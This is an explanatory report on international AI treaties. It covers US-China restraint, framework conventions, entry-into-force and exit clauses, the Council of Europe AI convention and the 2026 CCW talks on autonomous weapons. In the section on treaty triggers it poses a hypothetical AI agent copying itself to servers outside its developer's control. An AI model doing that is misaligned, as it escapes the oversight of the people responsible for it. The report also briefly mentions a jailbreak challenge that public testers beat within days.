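Martin and Kelly argued in November that mutual restraint is already rational for the United States and China. If they are right, the two countries need not trust each other before agreeing to it. The argument depends on how governments rank the possible outcomes. If each would most like to race while the other holds back, both have a reason to cheat, and a treaty needs strong enforcement from the start. If each prefers joint restraint even to winning the race, perhaps because it fears losing control of its own systems, then each mainly needs evidence that the other is holding back.

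In the second part of their argument, Martin and Kelly address that need by proposing constraints on development and deployment that independent auditors could check. If such checks already work, governments have less reason to delay a treaty until engineers perfect chip monitoring. Rules about a company's procedures might also stay useful longer than a FLOP limit, because auditors can apply them to a model of any size. But they would do less to slow AI down if a company could follow every procedure and keep building more powerful models.

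China has its own reason to resist an early deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Even an equal cap on both countries could preserve the American lead, since existing models would stay in use. Waiting until China caught up would remove this objection, but both countries would then have more powerful systems.

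### A framework convention as a compromise

States can use a framework convention to commit early to general aims and settle the details later. Villalobos and Maas explain that such conventions normally contain at least objectives, broad duties, and standing bodies such as a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The duties bind states from the start, even if they are as vague as a duty to take "measures" against a risk, which a state could meet in many ways.

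Villalobos and Maas think a single convention could prevent states from splitting between separate treaties. They imagine the United States and its allies agreeing on a model safety treaty, with limits loose enough to protect their technological lead, while China backs a treaty for developing countries focused on sharing AI's benefits. One convention could cover both subjects and leave disputes over detail to protocols. Its conference would also make it harder for powerful states to choose new negotiating partners for each issue, so weaker states could expect to take part in later talks.

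The same chapter compares how long other conventions took to produce working protocols:

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| UN climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol on biosafety | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources | 21 years |
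| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | About 4 months |

The ozone case is the exception. By the time states negotiated the Montreal Protocol, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer, and the few large companies that made the harmful chemicals were starting to look for substitutes. AI also depends on a few companies, but nobody has a harmless substitute for a more capable model.

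Framework conventions have problems besides delay. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who regards the need for a framework convention as a sign of political stalemate. States that cannot agree on details now may struggle just as much to agree on a later protocol. A state can also ratify the convention and refuse the protocols, as the United States did when it joined the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Some governments also treat the convention's minimum duties as all they need to do.

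Villalobos and Maas still favour a convention, but a hybrid one that sets detailed, immediately binding rules where states already agree and leaves the rest to protocols. They would add economic incentives, such as making access to other parties' markets or to some of AI's benefits conditional on compliance. Their example is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules on transporting waste and left liability for a protocol. The transport rules have proved far more useful than the liability protocol, which states adopted in 1999 but too few have ratified for it to enter into force.

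The outline by Cass-Beggs and colleagues for the think tank CIGI meets some of these criteria. It has the wide scope that Villalobos and Maas want, covering AI's benefits, its severe risks and the legitimacy of decisions about it, and it lists its protocols in advance. But it leaves its limits on dangerous AI and most new institutions until later, which gives it the weakness that Villalobos and Maas most want to avoid. They do not assess the outline themselves and describe their chapter as a complement to it. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the outline, commented on the chapter.

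Moving a few bans from the safety protocol into the convention could turn the outline into a hybrid. The convention would then be harder to sign quickly, and quick signing was the reason for choosing a framework. Villalobos and Maas believe that states already agree on enough to make a hybrid possible, and point to UN resolutions from 2024 that called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. That may be too optimistic, since governments can endorse the phrase without agreeing on which systems to forbid. One of the red lines the chapter suggests would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a broad version of that ban would be harder to negotiate than it would have been in 2024.

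### When the duties would start

States can sign a treaty early without taking on the full risk if its closing clauses delay its duties until enough others have joined. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it entered into force within a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years because any one of 44 listed states, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, can block it by not ratifying.

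An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and enough other states to cover most of the world's AI chips before taking effect. Early signatories would then not have to hold back while their main rivals raced ahead. The compute cap treaty requires only two ratifications, so it lacks this protection. With a high threshold, however, training could continue for years while the last necessary government decided whether to ratify.

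Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Governments applied the GATT, then the world's main trade agreement, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The United States and China could likewise suspend their largest AI training runs as soon as they signed a treaty, as far as their domestic laws allowed, while their legislatures considered it. Either could normally end the arrangement by telling the other that it no longer intended to join the treaty.

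Another option is to agree now on duties that would apply only after a defined event. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, did not expect the US-Chinese dialogue planned for September 2026 to produce a treaty. It proposed that the two governments define in advance what threat from uncontrollable AI would lead them to slow development. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues sets a similar condition for each model. Work on a model would have to stop only after a safety institute found that its risk was unacceptable.

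A trigger of this kind reduces what states give up by committing early. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis. A trigger would also help then, because governments could act faster if they had already agreed what to do.

Choosing the triggering event is difficult. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to servers outside its developer's control, and engineers delete the copies the same day. One government might call this the loss of control that the treaty describes, while the developer's own government might call it a security fault that was fixed. A trigger that required lasting damage would be easier to recognise but might come too late. Negotiators could reduce such disputes by listing observable events and letting an independent panel decide whether one had happened.

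### When the limits would end

Finke has published the most detailed study of how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation, that they cannot physically stop one another's AI projects, and that other states are behind but could catch up.

Finke separates conditions for relaxing the limits from conditions for ending the agreement, and expects the cap to be raised in gradual steps. None of the arms control and environmental agreements in the study has a test for deciding whether its purpose has been achieved. Their exit rules mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then. Drafters of an AI treaty therefore have few precedents if they want the limits to end once AI is safe.

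The study grades seven approaches on four qualities. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by respect for sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy means how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, verifiability means how clearly the parties could tell whether it had been met, and precedent means successful use in earlier treaties.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
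|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

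Basing exit on progress in safety is the only approach with a high grade for accuracy, but someone must decide how much progress is enough. An expert council could do so, although governments might weigh the risks differently and resent its power. The parties could instead set a technical test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its exit test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

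The simpler conditions have other faults. If the limits ended after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A period without incidents under the limits would also be little evidence of what would happen without them. If the limits ended when states created a joint AI project, any state whose participation the treaty required could keep them in place by refusing to join.

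Finke's solution is an AI agreement that would impose limits at once and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later. It borrows from the ozone convention but reverses the order, since that convention committed states to research first and left binding cuts for later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

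This is a sensible way to handle uncertain science, because governments would not need to know today what safe AI will look like. The deadline is more dangerous, because if an extension needs everyone's consent, one state that wants to race can end the limits by refusing both the proposed conditions and the extra two years. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead, but this would help only if the state that wanted to race had no veto in the group. A safer default would keep the limits in force until the parties agreed to relax them, but states might then hesitate to join.

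Nuclear treaties with fixed terms have been made permanent in some cases and have expired in others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed only one extension of up to five years. The two countries used that extension in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

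A fixed cap could also become much less restrictive within the five years. MIRI's drafters cite a threefold annual gain in efficiency. At that rate, developers could do about 243 times as much with the same computation after five years (3⁵ = 243), so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Unless limits on research slowed these gains, the parties would need to lower the cap regularly during the five years, well before they had to decide when to raise it.

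### How a state could leave early

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, states generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In those cases a state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But the drafters of AI treaties discuss non-parties at length, so a government would struggle to argue that this change was unforeseen.

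Most arms control treaties include an express right to leave. The usual wording lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

Notice periods can also cause disputes. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it said it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring a state that suspends its notice to start the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

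Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw from an AI agreement. The fastest large AI data centre so far took around four months to build, so the parties would have time to respond if a non-party began to build one. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

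MIRI's longer draft and the compute cap treaty both allow withdrawal, but they differ on how their limits would end. Finke reports that MIRI's limits would end only after experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked, strong controls existed on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project was proceeding with "due caution". These conditions relate directly to the danger, but phrases such as "due caution" are open to dispute. The compute cap treaty has no such conditions and relies on its yearly conference. MIRI's reviews take place only every three years, so the yearly conference gives governments more frequent chances to correct a mistake and companies more frequent chances to lobby for a higher limit.

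The consequences of leaving also differ. A state that left MIRI's agreement would by default lose access to the parties' AI chips and could still face a military strike, so the right to leave would be little use to a government that wanted to resume the AI race. A state that left the compute cap treaty might face few consequences, because its text leaves enforcement to later negotiation. This makes joining less risky, but it also gives less reassurance to a government worried about its rivals leaving.

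The length of the notice period would matter less if a departing state already had the chips. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could finish a training run at five times MIRI's limit in about 12 days. A government could assemble them lawfully at a declared site, give four months' notice and start training on the day it left. But inspectors would see the chips, and the other parties would have that time to negotiate or prepare a response. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is involved in an armed conflict. As a further safeguard, an AI treaty could keep a state bound while inspectors were investigating it for a breach.

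## The Council of Europe convention, a draft that became a signed treaty

While private groups were writing their drafts, governments negotiated their own AI treaty. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention deals with harms such as discrimination and unfair official decisions. Lawyers have examined its wording far more closely than that of any private draft, and comparing its published versions shows what states removed before they signed.

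### From feasibility study to signature

In May 2019, the Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. An expert committee published the study in December 2020. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, one option it proposed was a framework convention, partly to avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

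A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. Eleven states from outside the Council joined the talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. The European Union had its own delegation. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

The committee released four drafts: the Zero Draft in June 2022, a revised version in February 2023, a Consolidated Working Draft in July 2023 and a further draft that December. The committee finished in March 2024, and the ministers adopted the convention on 17 May. Nine states and the EU signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

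Much of the bargaining took place in a closed drafting group, without the civil society observers. In early 2023 the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, complained about leaks of delegations' positions, arguing that diplomats need to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. Two years later the secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory papers were still closed. A court interpreting an ambiguous term would therefore have the published drafts and the explanatory report, but not the arguments that governments made to one another.

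### Private companies

Under the Zero Draft, the convention would have covered private companies as well as public bodies, so it would have applied to a company that used AI to reject job applicants. The July 2023 draft dropped direct coverage of private companies, and no later version restored it.

Lamont's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) names the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom as the states that wanted to limit the convention to public bodies. The European Commission insisted on including companies because it wanted to protect the EU's AI Act, which was about to be adopted and regulates companies directly. But according to Freshfields' *Legally-binding international treaty on AI* (2024), the EU did not generally want the convention to go further than that Act.

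Article 3 contains the compromise. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover a firm that a ministry hired to screen applicants for government jobs. For a firm screening its own applicants, the state "shall address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

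Two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, think this clause is too vague. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) objects that neither the convention nor the explanatory report makes clear what the other measures could be. The report does say that a state need not pass new laws and may use "administrative and voluntary measures", but this partial answer may not reassure them. The Council of Europe justifies this kind of flexibility by the variety of legal systems and uses of AI, and expects states' approaches to companies to develop over time.

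Stoyanova thinks the clause requires more of governments than its critics believe. She compares it with the duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from harm by private parties, and finds it hard to distinguish clearly between its two options. On her reading, a government that did nothing about biased hiring software would be in breach. It would be much harder to challenge a government that had persuaded employers to adopt a weak voluntary code.

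The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government record of treaties, lists three declarations on how the convention will apply to companies. Norway promised when it signed to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU made the same promise in May 2026 and will keep it through the AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. It urged member states to accept full coverage when they ratify, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

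### National security and defence

The national security exemption was still unsettled in January 2024, two months before the talks ended. In the final text, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law. The explanatory report says the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activities, so it can also cover a private contractor.

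Babická and Giacomin compare this exemption unfavourably with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights. When a government cites national security to restrict a right such as privacy, the court usually asks whether the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The AI convention exempts national security activities without that test. Their objection is strong, but existing human rights law still applies. In 2023 the court ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester, and it could also rule against a member state that pleaded national security. People still lose the convention's additional protections, such as its requirements to assess risks and to document how a system works.

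The breadth of the exemption depends on what governments call security. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* calls the wording "particularly elastic" and points out that a state could apply the label even to tariffs on steel. To limit the exemption, the explanatory report keeps ordinary police work within the convention unless national security is at stake. It also keeps dual-use systems within the convention when they are used for purposes other than national security. Each government will initially decide for itself what the exemption covers, often in secret.

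The Parliamentary Assembly proposed amendments to narrow the exemption, but the ministers kept it. Support for an exemption extended beyond the United States and its allies. Babická and Giacomin report that the European Commission, which had fought to include companies, lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence. The AI Act contains a similar exclusion.

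The convention excludes national defence entirely because the Council's founding statute leaves defence out of the organisation's remit. The two lawyers respond that human rights law still applies to armed forces regardless of that remit, and the explanatory report states that international law continues to cover defence. Israel was among the first to sign, but analyst Nick Reiners noted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* that the convention would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

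### The strength of the duties

The committee also weakened states' obligations in the areas the convention still covered. The table compares three versions, based on Stoyanova's account.

| Subject | Zero Draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Final text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that one is dealing with an AI | A right to know | A right to know, with a human alternative where appropriate | States "seek to ensure" notice, "as appropriate for the context" |
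| Use of AI by public bodies | Needs a legal basis and a prior check of necessity and proportionality | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Bans | Some systems banned outright, others if nothing else would reduce an unacceptable risk | No set risk levels | States assess whether a ban is needed |
| National oversight | Supervisory authorities, with a procedure that could lead to a ban | Oversight "mechanisms" | Independent and impartial mechanisms with adequate powers |

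The Zero Draft assumed that any use of AI by public bodies interferes with human rights and therefore needs justification. The revised version of February 2023 limited this to systems "substantially informing" a decision, and by July the provision had been removed altogether. Under the February wording, a welfare office could have argued that its fraud-detection software wasn't covered because it only gave staff a hint.

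The final text has a similar threshold for remedies. States must document an AI system so that people can challenge it, but only if the system could "significantly" affect human rights. Stoyanova objects that human rights law normally offers a remedy for minor interferences too, and asks who would decide what is significant. People are also unlikely to complain if they never learn that an AI was involved, so the weak duty to give notice makes the remedies less useful.

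Civil society observers wanted firm prohibitions. In CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI*, Ian Barber of Global Partners Digital, which took part in the talks as an observer, regretted that the convention had none. He expected rules to differ between countries, because the AI Act would require EU members to ban practices such as social scoring, while other parties might allow them. He was still "cautiously optimistic" about the convention as a whole.

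The convention is shorter than the AI Act, but its approach to risk levels may have an advantage. Stoyanova argues that the lack of fixed categories does not necessarily make its duties weaker, and uses the Act as a contrast. The Act lists asylum as a sensitive area, but a system that helps officials examine asylum claims can avoid the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The convention has no high-risk category, and its general principles apply to every system within its scope. However, a general principle is also easier to satisfy than a detailed list of requirements.

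The explanatory report lowers expectations further by saying that the convention creates no new human rights. It also says that states may "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can comply by keeping laws it already has. This is sensible if those laws are good, though if they are poor, critics can appeal to the convention but have no specific rule to cite.

### Compliance by reporting

A party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. ICT4Peace points out that there is no common template, so each government will largely decide what to include. The conference meets when the Council's Secretary General considers it necessary or when most parties ask, and it can recommend how to interpret and apply the text. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state can leave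 on three months' notice.

Lawyers at Bird & Bird told clients that the convention's effect could be limited because it relies on reporting for compliance and has "no strict enforcement criteria", Computer Weekly reported. When the convention opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law who had contributed to the drafting for civil society, told Reuters that its principles and obligations were so broad and full of caveats that it was doubtful whether anyone could enforce them. The two objections reinforce each other, because vague duties can still have force if a court decides what they mean, and weak enforcement matters less if breaches are obvious to everyone.

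Reiners went further and said the treaty was not especially binding because states opt in to it. That is less persuasive, because every treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. A government that ratifies this one will have legal duties, even if they are hard to enforce.

Some enforcement could come indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI principles to help the court develop the law. An applicant in Norway could not sue under the AI convention in that court, but could claim a breach of the right to private life and cite the AI convention in support. People in the United States, Canada or Japan could not do this, because the court has no jurisdiction over those countries.

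### Signatures and ratifications

The convention will enter into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In late 2024, ICT4Peace thought this threshold was low enough for the convention to enter into force in early 2025. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, 20 states and the EU had signed by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. In June, the Council of Europe's website also listed the EU as the only party.

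| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| International organisations | European Union | European Union |

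The EU counts towards the five ratifications required but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more, at least three of them from members. No EU country has signed separately, and unless some do, the three member ratifications will have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Going by the October figures, even four ratifications in December 2026 would not bring the convention into force before spring 2027.

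### What the concessions bought

Lamont describes a common trade-off in which stricter human rights treaties tend to get fewer ratifications. The negotiators accepted looser terms to keep the United States, Canada and Japan involved. All five of the states he lists as wanting to leave companies out have since signed, but none has ratified. In March 2024, Lamont found it difficult to imagine the US Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. European states may therefore have weakened the text for the United States when it was never likely to be bound by it.

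It is hard to say how much stronger the convention would have been without the Americans. The EU did not want to go far beyond its own AI Act and pressed for a security exclusion too. The fixed risk levels were gone from the draft by February 2023, and Stoyanova could not document why because the talks were confidential. A treaty among European states alone might have covered companies by default, but for EU countries it would largely have repeated laws they were adopting anyway.

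The looser terms have not produced worldwide membership either. ICT4Peace compares the convention with the Council's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which had 76 parties by 2024 but not China, Russia or India. Governments that had not helped write that treaty were reluctant to join it, and states eventually negotiated another one at the UN. A state that took no part in drafting the AI convention can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party, according to a note from the Council's treaty office (Council of Europe, 2025). China would therefore need the approval of every existing party.

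The convention is a discouraging precedent for the private drafts. A group of mostly democratic states negotiated for about two years and could not agree to bind companies directly or to include national security. MIRI's agreement would stop companies from training their largest models and place military data centres under some form of monitoring, with China as a founding member. Governments might concede more if they feared a catastrophe than they did over biased software, but this negotiation does not show whether they would.

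The convention places no limit on the development of frontier AI. It has no compute threshold, and the Council of Europe says the convention "does not regulate technology". According to Babická and Giacomin, the original version expressly covered the design and development of AI systems. The final text exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model at many times MIRI's limit without any party breaching the convention. Once the company released the model, a party would have to address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but could try to do so with a voluntary code.

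## Draft rules on autonomous weapons and the November 2026 decision

The Council of Europe convention does not cover national defence, so governments have discussed military AI elsewhere. They have spent thirteen years in Geneva discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Several groups of states have drafted rules for these weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to write an international instrument on them but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

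### A treaty with room for new weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention from 1980 with 128 parties. It has five protocols on particular types of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. In 1995, states agreed a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons hoped to get those rules agreed before the weapons were used, too.

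Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons also had existing law to work from. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Governments could therefore ask how a machine would meet duties they had already accepted. People drafting a treaty on frontier AI have no comparable rules on training models.

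According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place from 2014 to 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. CCW decisions need consensus, so any party can block them, which may be why states wary of new restrictions like the forum. Russia, Israel and India favoured it in their replies to the UN Secretary-General, which he published with his report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

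### The drafts and the chair's text

In July 2022 Argentina, the Philippines, Nigeria and ten other countries proposed a complete Protocol VI to the convention, and they revised it in May 2023. None of the leading military powers joined them. *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists a rival text of principles and good practices from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. In 2023 those six countries and Poland also proposed draft articles, with prohibitions based on existing humanitarian law. Pakistan submitted elements of a legal instrument in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

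Many states support a two-tier approach, under which an instrument would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and regulate the rest. States disagree mainly over how far the ban should go. Ireland would include weapons that are not sufficiently predictable, controllable or understandable, and several states would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people. Other governments would forbid only what existing law already forbids.

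From 2024 the experts worked on a single draft by their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, follows the two-tier structure. It prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use in which the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention.

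The text uses "is prohibited" for the bans but "should" for most of these limits, so many of the practical rules might have been only recommendations even in a binding treaty. It also does not provide for international inspections, and leaves states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents.

### What governments objected to

Russia told the Secretary-General that the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons made the issue difficult to address. It proposed a definition covering "fully autonomous uncrewed technical weapons, other than ammunition", that operate without any operator involvement. Ireland preferred the Red Cross definition, which covers any weapon designed to select and attack targets without human intervention after activation.

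The choice of definition matters for a drone that a soldier launches to circle an area and dive on any radar it detects. The Red Cross definition covers this drone, but Russia's might not, because a soldier launched it and an army could call it ammunition. In its own submission, the United States had considered a definition unnecessary because humanitarian law applies to every weapon, but it now accepted that disagreement about the weapons had led to "divergent perspectives about future outcomes". Ireland argued that rules should follow what a weapon does, because a definition based on technical features would soon become outdated.

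Several governments thought existing law was enough. Russia saw "no convincing grounds for imposing any new limitations or restrictions". It took the same position in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland agreed that weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law were already illegal, but wanted new rules to clarify how the law applied.

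Ireland has the better argument, because existing law relies heavily on governments checking their own weapons. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. As Russia pointed out, the protocol sets no procedure for these reviews and does not require states to publish them. Russia considered a universal procedure "futile" and supported only voluntary exchanges of good practice. Under that approach, other states would have little way of knowing whether a review had been adequate.

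Governments also feared losing useful weapons. Russia argued that autonomous systems could perform better than human operators, make fewer mistakes and reduce the risk to civilians. Israel said they could serve "both military necessity and humanitarian considerations", and India warned against stigmatising the technology. Breaking Defense (2023) described an American concern that a treaty would restrict even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it.

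Other states told the Secretary-General that autonomous weapons could make governments more willing to use force and cause conflicts to escalate faster. Both sides could be right, since a more accurate weapon may spare civilians in each attack but also make attacks more common. Rules on testing and human control could preserve some of the benefits, but Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

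Some governments would accept rules if they were not binding. In 2023 the US State Department said it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". The United States gave fuller reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares the conference documents. The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

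A voluntary text has the advantage of flexibility, but a government could abandon it whenever it became inconvenient. Several states told the Secretary-General that voluntary measures could serve only until a treaty was ready. Japan, which in 2024 also preferred "effective rules" to binding ones, stressed the need to include countries with advanced technology. A treaty without them would restrict its members but not some of the most capable armies.

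### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty had a clear majority before the conference. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland wrote their *Working paper* (2025) on behalf of 44 participants in the talks, including France, Germany and Pakistan. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

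The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its Friday deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining from the viewpoint of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

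At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal under discussion was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

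The session was closed and the final document names no objectors, so Løvold's account of Russia's role rests partly on what delegates said. But the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

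The experts must now draw up an instrument by consensus, without deciding its legal form in advance. It must set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and explain how states should implement them. The experts will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. They will meet for ten days in each of 2027 and 2028, and report to the parties in 2028. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

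| Text | What it would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
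| Decision of 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Supporters of a treaty got a 2028 deadline but no commitment to negotiate a treaty. The United States did not get its five-year timetable or a decision that the instrument would be non-binding. Because both the experts and the parties decide by consensus, Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol in 2028.

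### The wording that survived

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Under the new mandate, they have moved from elements to the instrument itself, which is progress, but they have kept the main compromise by again postponing the decision on its nature.

The conference also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed on 4 September, which are weaker than the chair's earlier draft. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had welcomed the chair's draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt that draft or a stronger version. On the day of the decision, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. Austria later complained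 that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

| Provision | Chair's text, December 2025 | Elements agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Similar, but excludes attacks where a person chooses the specific target and the timing |
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban on use if the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects | No specific ban |
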